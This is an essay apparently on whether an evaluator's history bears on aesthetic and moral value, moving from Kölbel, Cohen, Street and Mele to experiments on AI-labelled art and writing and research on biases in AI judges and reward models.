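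The painting's history can matter too, but only to some judges. Kölbel allows that a viewer's dispositions may change when she learns that a work is only a very good copy, and he counts the painter and the period among the features that can cause a response. If favourable conditions include knowing who painted each canvas, Marta may delight only in El Greco's, while a visitor who doesn't care who painted them delights in both. Whether production history affects beauty would then vary from judge to judge.

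### Absurd verdicts and ideal judges

Kölbel argues that even if any response profile can make a verdict correct, we can still fault someone who ranks Ogilby level with Milton, because we assess judges in several independent ways. We can ask how reliably a judge's verdicts match her own dispositions, how well she detects the features that cause responses, as Sancho's kinsmen detected leather and iron in the wine, and whether her response profile is a good one to have. Someone who ranks Ogilby with Milton either has misjudged what she would enjoy or has a taste that we think nobody should have. Kölbel's own example is Fungus the Bogeyman, a character who delights in rotten eggs and correctly judges them delicious, even though we think poorly of his taste.

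This explains why some verdicts look mistaken whoever gives them, but it falls short of the standard of taste Hume wanted, because Kölbel leaves open whether the assessment of response profiles also depends on the judge. If it does, Ogilby's admirers can condemn our taste as correctly as we condemn theirs.

One could avoid this by tying beauty to the responses of an ideal judge, as Hume came close to doing with the joint verdict of his critics. Marta or Leo would then be correct to call the painting beautiful if and only if an ideal judge would respond to it with pleasure, so they could not both be right. Kölbel thinks this is the wrong model for aesthetic concepts. When people's verdicts match their own responses but persistently differ from an ideal judge's, we don't conclude that they misunderstand the word "beautiful". The ideal-judge model also weakens the connection with motivation.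 Marta has some reason to go and see a painting that would please her, but the fact that it would please somebody else gives her no such reason unless she resembles that person or wants to.

Kölbel admits that the familiar remark "It's beautiful, but not to my taste" suggests an ideal judge. "This is delicious, but I don't like it" sounds much stranger, so his account is more convincing for food and jokes than for beauty.

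It also has to explain why Marta and Leo argue at all if both are right. Kant held that anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone agree. Kölbel thinks this is an exaggeration, because we expect agreement mainly from people whose taste we think we share. But he adds that to assert something is to propose that the others in the conversation accept it. When Leo says "No, it isn't", he rejects Marta's proposal, which he can do without thinking that she has misjudged.

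### Why the moral case is harder

Under a parallel schema for morality, a judge would be correct to call an act bad if and only if the judge is disposed, under favourable conditions, to disapprove of it morally. Kölbel sees advantages in this. It would explain why moral judgements tend to motivate people, and it fits his impression that we expect people's moral verdicts to match their own approval and disapproval.

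But suppose a landlord evicts a dying tenant, and Marta disapproves while Leo, even on reflection, does not. Marta can easily grant that Leo is right, by his own standards, not to call the *Toledo* beautiful. It would be very odd for her to grant that he also uses the concept *bad* correctly when he refuses to apply it to the eviction. If his reactions differ enough from those she would expect of an ideal moral judge, she may even doubt that he has the concept.

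We therefore seem to require people to follow their own moral responses and also to agree with an ideal judge, and nobody whose responses differ from the ideal judge's can do both. Kölbel considers two descriptions of this conflict and is satisfied with neither. If both requirements belong to our moral concepts, the concepts are incoherent. If only the first does, people persistently mistake the second for part of the concept, although nothing in their behaviour suggests that they treat it as separate. He is not sure that there is a better account on which neither the concepts nor their users are at fault.

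There may be a way out, because the requirement to follow one's own responses is weaker in morality than he supposes. An argument may persuade someone that eating meat is wrong, although she still feels no disapproval when she sees a steak. We might call her insensitive or a hypocrite, but we wouldn't say she had failed to understand "wrong". If this is right, we can drop the requirement for moral concepts and keep it for *funny*.

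### Cohen and the accidents of upbringing

If Marta had grown up in Leo's family, she might have been as bored by El Greco as he is. This needn't trouble her if beauty depends on the judge, because she would then have been right not to call the painting beautiful. The thought that she might have judged differently with another upbringing is more unsettling when it concerns beliefs that can't both be true.

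The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up among communists in Montreal. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, published in 2000, he imagined identical twins who are separated at birth and grow up to be a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Each then realises that if she had grown up in her sister's place, she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs. Cohen thought this realisation should make it harder for both to keep their convictions.

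Cohen found the same problem in academic philosophy. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) recounts that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to believe in a distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which do not. Those trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, tended to reject it. Cohen accepted the distinction, but he might have become a follower of Quine if he had gone to Harvard.

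Cohen put the worry as an argument:

1. It is irrational to believe p rather than a rival claim q if you know that you have no good reason to prefer p.
2. You have no good reason to prefer p if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds for it are better than other people's grounds for q.
3. Many people who believe what their upbringing taught them can see that their grounds are no better than those of people who learned a rival belief.
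4. So these people's beliefs are irrational.

He was not sure that the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say where it went wrong. The argument allows that the twins have grounds for their beliefs, since both have reflected on their faith. Their upbringing explains why they *differ*. The argument does not apply to everyone who would have believed otherwise with different parents. A man who learned as a child that the earth is round might have grown up believing it was flat, but his evidence that it is round is overwhelming.

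One reply is that a Catholic community understands the case for Catholicism more deeply than outsiders do, and so has better grounds for its beliefs than they realise. Cohen thought this explained how intelligent people come to disagree but gave neither twin a reason to keep her beliefs. The Catholic twin has no reason to think that Presbyterians understand their own case less deeply.

Brian Barry offered a counterexample from aesthetics. Two people see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but disagree about how good it is because they weigh them differently. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that it depends on how they explain their disagreement. Each can comfortably persist if she thinks her own sensibility is superior. But he found it peculiar for them to go on disagreeing if both attribute the disagreement to their backgrounds.

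Kölbel's account gives Barry a better defence than claiming a superior sensibility. An evaluator's upbringing raises Cohen's problem only when her verdict competes with other people's. If the quality of a play depends on the judge, the two spectators' verdicts do not compete in the way Cohen's argument requires, and each spectator's background may explain why her verdict is correct for her.

### When an origin undermines a belief

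In *You just believe that because* (White 2010), the discussion starts from the difference between a cause of a belief and a ground for it. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is part of what causes his belief, and it is also a reason to hold it. "You just believe that because you went to Oxford" mentions a cause that is not a reason. But somebody who has such a cause for a belief may have good reasons for it as well. White and others therefore reply to arguments like Cohen's that a causal origin undermines a belief only under further conditions. A believer has cause for concern if the origin gives her reason to think one of the following:

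- Nothing that bears on the truth of the belief sustains it.
- The process that produced the belief had no tendency to produce true beliefs, and she has no independent support for it.
- People with a rival belief have grounds that are just as good as hers.

Jones (2002) discusses the view that we cannot go on believing something once we accept a certain type of explanation of why we believe it, a constraint closely related to the first of these conditions. He quotes Barbara Winters, who held that nobody can consciously believe p while thinking that no considerations of truth sustain the belief. Cohen's twins are not in that position, since both have arguments they take to support their faith.

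Hypnosis would meet the condition about unreliable processes if the hypnotist chose which beliefs to implant by tossing a coin. If he had made a woman believe that a bridge was safe, she should doubt that belief once she learned how she got it, though an engineer's report could restore her confidence. Upbringing is harder to assess because parents pass on many true beliefs.

*Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* applies the condition about rival grounds to Cohen's own case. An Oxford philosopher should lose confidence immediately if she thinks that the Harvard philosophers' reasons, considered impartially, are just as weighty as hers, and that each side is merely more familiar with its own. This conclusion depends mostly on the equality of the grounds, since the twins would face the same difficulty if they had come to differ by chance. Cohen himself said that coming from upbringing is neither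 necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be irrational. The story about the twins mainly removes the comforting explanation that one of them reasons better. Boot's essay *Paradoxes of Conviction*, which takes its title from Cohen's lecture, goes further and claims that Cohen's argument is fallacious.

Whether a believer finds her own grounds better depends on what she may use to compare them. The Catholic twin will find hers better if she may rely on her arguments for Catholicism, but probably can't if she must set aside everything her sister disputes. Setting aside disputed premises is a reasonable demand when the premises still shared are enough to decide the question, as they are for the shape of the earth. But when *all* of a person's evaluative beliefs are in question, she has nothing evaluative left with which to judge them.

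### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against *realism* about value, which she defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument concerns all our evaluative beliefs and starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. People in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants.

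She thinks selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly. It acted on unreflective tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it, and these tendencies later shaped the judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our considered values would probably have been very different too.

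A realist must say how evolution's influence on our evaluative judgements relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgements the way wind and tides push a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat could arrive only by luck, and most of our evaluative judgements are likewise probably false. Street considers the reply that rational reflection can correct for this influence. She answers that we can only test some of our values against others, and if evolution has distorted all of them, the values we use for testing are distorted too.

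If there is a relation, the obvious explanation for a realist is that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp evaluative truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which a judgement such as "I should return this favour" helped our ancestors because it got them to return favours, whether or not it was true. She argues that it is simpler and clearer, and that it better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

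Antirealists hold that value depends on our attitudes, so on their view the evolutionary forces that shaped those attitudes also helped determine what is valuable. The same holds for dispositional theories such as Lewis's, which posit no independent values that evolution could have caused us to miss.

Realists have resisted both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about knowledge that realists already faced. His strategy lets a realist reason from an evaluative assumption, but Street thinks evolution has put such assumptions in question. The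 dilemma is strongest against realists who can't explain why evolution should have led us anywhere near the truth. But it gives Marta no reason to trust Leo's judgement over her own, because both have the same evolutionary past.

### Values that somebody implanted

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele compared two people who now have the same values but acquired them differently. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she came to value it in the ordinary way. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after long reflection, cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers who erase Beth's competing values overnight and implant Ann's. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann and endorses her new values when she reflects on them.

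Mele holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. The example keeps the evaluators' present condition the same and varies only their past, as the forged *Toledo* example does with paintings. If he is right, two people with the same present psychology can differ in autonomy.

Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, held that a person's responsibility depends on whether she *identifies* with the desires that move her, which roughly means wanting to be moved by them, and not on how she came to have those desires or to identify with them. In a later reply to critics, he accepted that if someone manipulates a person into having a whole new character, she is responsible for what she does from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway.

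Frankfurt is right that nobody chooses her values from nothing. But Ann could question what her teachers told her as her values developed, and she could have given up philosophy. Beth had used the same abilities to arrive at different values, which the brainwashers then replaced. This seems a good reason to say that Beth's new values are less her own, at least on the first morning. The difference is less clear if she has lived with them for twenty years and had many chances to reject them. By then Mele's best argument is that the implanted values also governed Beth's reflection, but Ann also reflects using values that her upbringing gave her.

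The implantation can make Beth less autonomous without making her a worse judge. Suppose she and Ann judge an essay prize, notice the same arguments and respond to them in the same way. On Kölbel's schema, a verdict that is correct for Ann is then correct for Beth. If there is instead an independent fact about which essay is best, their verdicts will be both right or both wrong.

### Three roles for an evaluator's history

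An evaluator's past can help *make* something valuable. A widow may treasure a ring because of her marriage, and its value for her seems to depend on that marriage having actually taken place. If brainwashers gave Beth false memories of a marriage, she might treasure a ring just as much, but she would be mistaken about what she had. Kölbel's schema can't capture this difference if the two women have the same dispositions, because in his account a judge's past affects what is correct for her only by shaping her current dispositions.

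An evaluator's past can also give her *access* to value that is already there. Practice does this for Hume's critic, and repeated listening does it for Ransom's listener to twelve-tone music. The listener's training explains how she came to hear the order in a new piece, but it didn't create that order. Another listener with the same skill would hear it too, even if somebody had implanted the skill overnight.

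Finally, a judge's past can be a reason to *distrust* her verdict. If the dean had told the brainwashers to make Beth favour his own students, the other members of the prize committee should be wary of her ranking even if they can't see anything wrong with it. Her bias wouldn't make the essays any better or worse. The committee could check her rankings of anonymous essays against those of judges it trusts, and could check a trained AI judge the same way. If she proved reliable over enough cases, how she came by her values would give the committee much less reason to discount her opinion.

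## Machine-made works and experiments on told origins, 2004 to 2026

The prize committee could test Beth by giving her the same essay twice, once under the name of one of the dean's students and once under a stranger's. If her marks differed, the essay could not be the reason. Psychologists have run this kind of test on groups for more than twenty years. They show everyone the same poem or painting, tell different people different things about its origin, and compare the ratings.

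These experiments resemble the case of the two *Toledos*, except that El Greco's canvas and the copy have different pasts. A label experiment uses one work with one past and varies only what people believe about it. Other researchers show people human-made and machine-made works without saying which are which, so the works themselves differ.

| Design | The object | Its actual history | What people believe about its origin |
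|---|---|---|---|
| One work under different labels | Same | Same | Varies with the label |
| An original and an exact duplicate, with their histories disclosed | Same | Different | Varies with the history |
| A blind comparison of human-made and machine-made works | Different | Different | Whatever people guess |

If people prefer machine-made pictures in a blind comparison, those pictures may simply look better. Label experiments rule out that explanation because the object stays the same and only its stated origin changes.

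### Stated effort

In 2004 Justin Kruger and three colleagues asked people to judge a poem. As Big Think recounts, they told half the participants it had taken four hours to write and gave the other half a different figure. People thought the poem was better if they believed more work had gone into it. Kruger's group called this the *effort heuristic*, because people seemed to use the effort behind a work as a rough guide to its quality. According to the encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic*, another experiment used paintings.

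Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023). According to *The effort heuristic*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, they confirmed the result of the second, but their first attempt at the poem experiment failed and a revised attempt gave mixed results.

The effect also depends on which beliefs about art people have in mind. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Whether participants took effort as a sign of quality depended on which reminder they received. Changing whether they judged quality or talent first had a similar influence, so effort is not a very reliable guide to quality.

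### Originals and duplicates

George Newman and Paul Bloom asked why people value an original more than an identical duplicate. In the five experiments of *Art and authenticity* (2012), participants read about imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an object. The researchers varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the circumstances in which the original and the duplicate were made.

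The psychologists Newman and Bloom proposed two explanations for why people value originals. People may value an original as the result of a unique creative act, which the psychologists call a *performance*, as when someone admires El Greco's achievement. They may also value it because the artist physically touched it, as if some special quality had rubbed off, which the psychologists call *contagion*. Contagion may also be why someone treasures Diana's dress. The British Psychological Society reports that the results supported both explanations, and that even a very close copy falls short in both respects.

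Later experiments cast some doubt on these explanations. *The Mind in the Object* reports studies that compared handmade objects with machine-made ones, and symbolic content from a person with symbolic content from software. People valued objects as expressions of a human mind when the objects were symbolic, but not when they were only functional or aesthetic. Neither physical touch, creative performance, uniqueness nor scarcity could explain the result. If this is right, people may care much less about the origin of a chair than about the origin of a letter.

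Newman and Bloom's cases come closest to the philosophers' examples, because the duplicates match but have different histories. The cases were imaginary, though, so the answers show what people think about originals in principle, which may differ from how they would respond to two matching canvases on a wall.

### Human and AI labels on the same work

The broadest evidence on AI labels comes from *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis that covers three kinds of response to a picture.

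| Kind of response | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled effect of knowing that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory and motor | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Emotion and valuation | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

The effect varied with the viewers' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. Much of the variation between studies remained unexplained, and de Rooij concluded that the bias is probably not a structural feature of how people respond to AI art. He says in PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the bias seemed particularly strong in online studies. The pooled figures may therefore not hold for gallery visitors.

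For writing, the largest body of evidence is a series of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these reliably removed the effect.

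Results varied across the experiments in the series. In one, with 2,755 readers, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people judged short stories. Their later, much larger set of evidence deserves more weight.

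Perceived authenticity accounted statistically for the drop in ratings. This fits the idea that readers want a story to come from somebody's experience, but the researchers measured authenticity without varying it separately, so a general dislike of AI could have lowered both perceived authenticity and the ratings. The experiments did not test how good AI writing is, as Raj points out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, because the text stayed the same whatever readers believed about its origin.

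A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had the AI model Claude write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, shown with the name of a fictitious American writer, Claude's name or no author. The 254 participants in the final analysis rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it. The average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, and chance could easily have produced these differences.

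This result is compatible with that of the larger series. The rating with Claude's name was about 4 per cent lower than the rating with the human name, close to the 6.2 per cent that Raj and his colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect an effect of this size, and the result is also compatible with no effect. Another 43 people had failed to remember the supposed author, so some readers may hardly have noticed the label.

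The label had a far larger effect on beliefs about effort. Readers who saw the human name estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write (geometric mean), while those who saw Claude's name estimated 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it. The effort heuristic may explain this, but readers who liked the story may also have inferred that it took longer.

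Readers who disliked AI were more willing to recommend the story when it carried a human author's name, while readers with very positive views of AI were not. An average effect near zero can therefore hide differences between readers.

Earlier work found a similar division. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as AI-made. In the third experiment, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the effect appeared only among people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human.

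### Works without labels

In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by image generators, and asked readers to identify the human-made ones. More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Respondents' two most common favourites were both made by AI.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 9,152 respondents who had chosen a favourite picture and judged whether a human or AI made it. These respondents called their favourite human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after allowing for differences between respondents and between pictures. The association between choosing a picture as a favourite and calling it human-made was positive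 for all 50 pictures, and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as the label experiments suggest, or they may infer that a person made it because it moves them. Chen and colleagues tested whether liking and belief in a human author are still associated when the rating comes first. They reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale, although the AI poems had higher ratings overall. The order of the tasks favours the explanation that readers inferred authorship from liking, but doesn't establish it, since they may have begun to suspect who the author was while still reading.

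When nobody told them where the pictures came from, 47 per cent of the people with the most negative opinion of AI art chose an AI-made favourite, against 60 per cent of those with the most positive opinion. Choosing at random would have given 52 per cent. Much of the hostility in the first group therefore seems to concern the pictures' origin rather than how they look.

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, also found that preferences leaned towards AI-made works. Blind tests like these don't show that machines make better art, because the results depend on which works the researchers choose. In the blog's test, for example, people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, and they presumably didn't send in their failures.

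### AICAN and the missing category

An earlier blind test led to a philosophical dispute about whether machine-made images have the kind of history that art needs. AICAN, an image-making system from the Art & AI Lab at Rutgers University, has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that assesses them. The discriminator learned from more than 80,000 images covering five centuries of Western art, each labelled by style. Training rewarded the generator for images that resembled the art in this collection and penalised it for images that fitted an established style. The aim was to produce images that viewers would accept as art but could not easily assign to a style.

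AICAN's developers mixed its images with abstract expressionist paintings and works from the 2016 Art Basel fair. They reported that 75 per cent of participants could not reliably tell them apart. On several scales, participants rated the machine's images above the human works. Marian Mazzone and Ahmed Elgammal, who worked on the system, concluded that its images should count as art.

Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, answers with Walton's criteria for the correct category of a work. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

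1. Judgements about a work's aesthetic properties are correct or incorrect only if there is a correct category in which to perceive it.
2. Fitting a category well, or looking good in it, is not enough to make the category correct.
3. What remains is the artist's intention and the categories that the artist's society recognises.
4. AICAN cannot intend anything, and its training steers it away from recognised styles.
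5. So no category is the correct one for its images, and people can disagree about their aesthetic properties without anyone being wrong.

The second step is Walton's point that a work can fit perfectly into an invented category. A song by Stravinsky, for example, fits the class of works whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds.

Savčić illustrates the conclusion with one of Mondrian's grids of coloured rectangles. Someone who knows his style may find it vivid or dense, while someone who sees it simply as a painting may find it sparse or cold. The first viewer is right about Mondrian's picture, but neither would be right if AICAN had produced the same image. She compares AICAN's images to clouds and mountains, which we can find beautiful even though there is no correct way to see them.

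The comparison of AICAN's images with clouds leaves out much of their history. The Rutgers lab chose the training images and designed the signals so that viewers would accept the results as new art. Galleries around the world have shown the images, and one sold for $16,000. The developers plainly expected an audience to see them as contemporary art, and their society had an established category of abstract art long before AICAN existed. At least for broad categories, then, the images come close to having the intention and social recognition that Walton required.

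Savčić anticipates part of this reply. She grants that an AICAN output may count as an image, as digital art or as abstract, but says that correct judgement needs narrower categories, such as the style of a particular artist. A developer's expectation about thousands of outputs may be too general to establish such a category. But the same problem can arise with human artists. Walton thought there was probably no way to decide whether Giacometti's figures should be seen simply as sculptures, and so as frail and emaciated, or as thin metal sculptures, a narrower category in which thinness is standard. If that uncertainty doesn't stop the figures from being works of art with some definite aesthetic properties, it shouldn't disqualify AICAN's images either.

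Her argument also covers only images that no human artist has modified, and it weakens as people take a larger part. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a stormy landscape in El Greco's manner, rejects forty results and exhibits the forty-first. This person has a particular picture in mind, chooses a recognised style and expects the audience to know it. Walton's historical criteria seem to favour seeing the picture as a landscape of that kind, even though the person didn't paint it.

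People already interpret AI outputs in light of facts about the model that produced them. Hullman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, summarises a paper she wrote with Ari Holtzman and Andrew Gelman. They compare the attention people give to a model's training data, size and training process with the way museum visitors read the placard beside a painting. But they see no clear way to decide which facts bear on what a model's output means. On this view, machine-made images are difficult because they have too much history, which is closer to the trouble philosophers had in limiting the facts on which aesthetic properties depend.

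The reply to Savčić does not support the object-only view, because both sides accept that history matters. They disagree about whether the machine's image has a relevant history.

### From verdicts to value

Todasco and Cesare assigned the author names at random, so readers in every group had broadly similar underlying dispositions. Everything in the widest of the four candidate bases therefore stayed the same. Only people's verdicts could change, as when a gallery corrects the label on the forged *Toledo*.

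To get from such verdicts to a conclusion about value, one needs an argument like this:

1. People rate a work lower when they believe that a machine made it.
2. Informed and careful judges would do the same when the belief is true.
3. If such judges would rank one exact duplicate below another because of its origin, it is less valuable.
4. So a machine-made work can be less valuable than an exact duplicate that a person made.

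The experiments support the first claim, at least on average, but support the second only weakly, since most participants were not practised critics and many had only just encountered the work. No rating experiment can establish the third claim, the further premise, because it concerns which verdicts have authority over value.

Philosophers who think value consists in the responses of suitable judges will accept that premise, as long as suitable judges know where a work came from. Those who think good judges merely detect value can treat the ranking as evidence. Moore would reject the premise for any value he considered intrinsic, and a formalist would say that judges of beauty should ignore what they know about a work's origin.

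Accepting the premise does not show that history matters independently of evaluators. Perhaps a machine-made picture is worth less only because people care who made it. De Rooij thinks the effect of age in his meta-analysis suggests a generational shift in how audiences think about AI in art. If a later generation stopped caring, the difference in value would disappear on a flexible reading of a dispositional theory, but not on a rigid reading, which ties value to the responses of present judges.

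### The case for calling the effect a bias

Psychologists often call the lower ratings a bias against AI. The word is fair if people are rating a property that doesn't depend on origin, most clearly how a picture looks. If an AI label makes a picture's colours seem duller, people are mistaken, since the colours are the same under either label. The small sensory effects in de Rooij's meta-analysis suggest that this sometimes happens, although they rest on only six studies.

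Other findings also suggest that verdicts can reveal more about the judge than the work, because they vary with the judge's beliefs about art and creativity. In Cho and Schwarz's experiments, the influence of effort depended on which idea about art people had in mind. In *Defending humankind*, one effect appeared only among people with strong views about human creativity. But if creativity does require a human mind, those people were the only ones who drew the right conclusion from the label.

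It is reasonable to rate a work lower on some measures after learning that a machine made it. Readers who estimated that Claude's story took a few minutes to write were surely closer to the truth than those who guessed more than two hours. Danto thought that a work can be deep only if somebody meant something by it. Someone who likewise thinks that creativity depends on how a work was made can rate a machine's painting as less creative without misjudging the painting itself. The larger effects that de Rooij found for knowledge and meaning are therefore harder to dismiss as bias than the effects on how a picture looks.

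Adler (2023) criticizes the preference for originals, arguing that the art market's norm of authenticity is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction its participants have agreed on. This seriously challenges the use of prices as evidence of artistic worth. But it doesn't show that history is irrelevant to worth, or even that the prices are mistaken, since a banknote also owes its value to an agreement.

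The contagion effect looks more like a mistake. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes it as magical thinking, in which people wrongly feel that an artist's essence has passed into the canvas. Yet *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that contagion effects don't clearly lead us away from correct judgements about art, even if they have magical roots. Carolyn Korsmeyer goes further in *Touch and the Experience of the Genuine* (2012), arguing that genuineness is itself an aesthetic property and that the sense of touch gives us the impression of contact with the real thing.

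The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* takes a sensible middle position, that learning a thing is authentic should start our reflection on its value, not end it. Two visitors may both prize Lincoln's pen far above its duplicate, and would give it the same score on a seven-point scale, but for different reasons. One thinks some of his greatness has passed into the wood, a reason she would have to give up if she thought about it. The other prizes the pen because Lincoln used it to free slaves, which is true and which she can still consider a good reason after reflection.

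## What the verdicts of AI judges vary with, 2023 to 2026

An *AI judge* is an AI model that people use to score, rank or assess texts, images, answers or actions. Researchers can train two judges differently and give both the same text. This is close to raising the same museum visitor twice to see how a different education would have changed her opinion of the *Toledo*, which nobody can do. Researchers can also keep one judge as it is and change only the name of the text's author.

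### How a language model becomes a judge

A language model is a network that first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. That text includes reviews and arguments about books, so the model already learns which words of praise and blame tend to go with which kinds of writing.

Developers then train the model on preferences. They collect pairs of answers to the same request, and a person or another AI model picks the better answer in each pair. From these choices they can train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score r. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

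P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. To "prefer" an answer, in this sense, is only to score it higher. Suppose that two judges with different training score the same pair of answers. The scores are invented:

| | r(a) | r(b) | r(a) − r(b) | P(a preferred to b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
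| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Judge 1 favours a, and Judge 2 favours b with probability 0.62. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to all of Judge 2's scores would leave its preferences unchanged. Training makes the recorded choices more probable by reducing a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the judge gives to the recorded choice. If a person chose a, the penalty is 0.31 for Judge 1 and 0.97 for Judge 2, so training would change Judge 2's scores more.

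Developers can also use the scores to tune a chat model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this tuning approximates:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The probability π that the tuned model gives answer y to prompt x is the original model's probability π₀, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The number β sets how much the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model is four times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", the reward for "love" is one point higher, and β is 1. The tuned model is still about one and a half times as likely to answer "freedom", because 4/e is about 1.47. Preference training can therefore leave much of the earlier training in place.

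Finally, somebody tells the chat model in a prompt what to assess, often with a *rubric* (a list of criteria and a scale). A chat model that writes a mark out of seven isn't necessarily applying the preference formula, but its training still affects which mark it is likely to write.

Christian and colleagues tested how much a reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built on. They examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, using 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, 2.33 of the Llama-based models' top ten words were about achievement, compared with none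 of the Gemma-based models' top ten.

The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before any preference training. It persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both, using identical preference data and settings. Only the starting model varied, so this is unusually clean evidence that a judge's past affects its verdicts. One-word answers are very different from literary criticism, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar effect for longer answers. Reward models ranked the outputs of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data their developers had used.

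### Whether judges favour their own answers

Early research on AI judges found that they often agreed with people but also tended to favour their own answers, which researchers call *self-preference*. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) traces this finding to 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues, which also found that verdicts varied with an answer's length and its position in the prompt.

An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If a strong model answers most questions correctly and its rival does not, a fair judge would usually pick the strong model's answers, even if the judge was that same model. To separate bias from accurate judgment, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a proxy for an answer's actual quality, and counts as self-preference only the amount by which a judge's score for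 its own answer exceeds the gold score. For mathematics and programming, researchers can check which answer is right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this control is too weak. A model that fails a hard problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is correct. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by guessing, and would do the same for anyone else's. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the competing answer the same, and calculated:

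excess = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for the other model's wrong answer)

On a set of mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1 per cent, only 20.0 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the probability was 30.6 per cent, which was 5.1 points lower than for other models' wrong answers.

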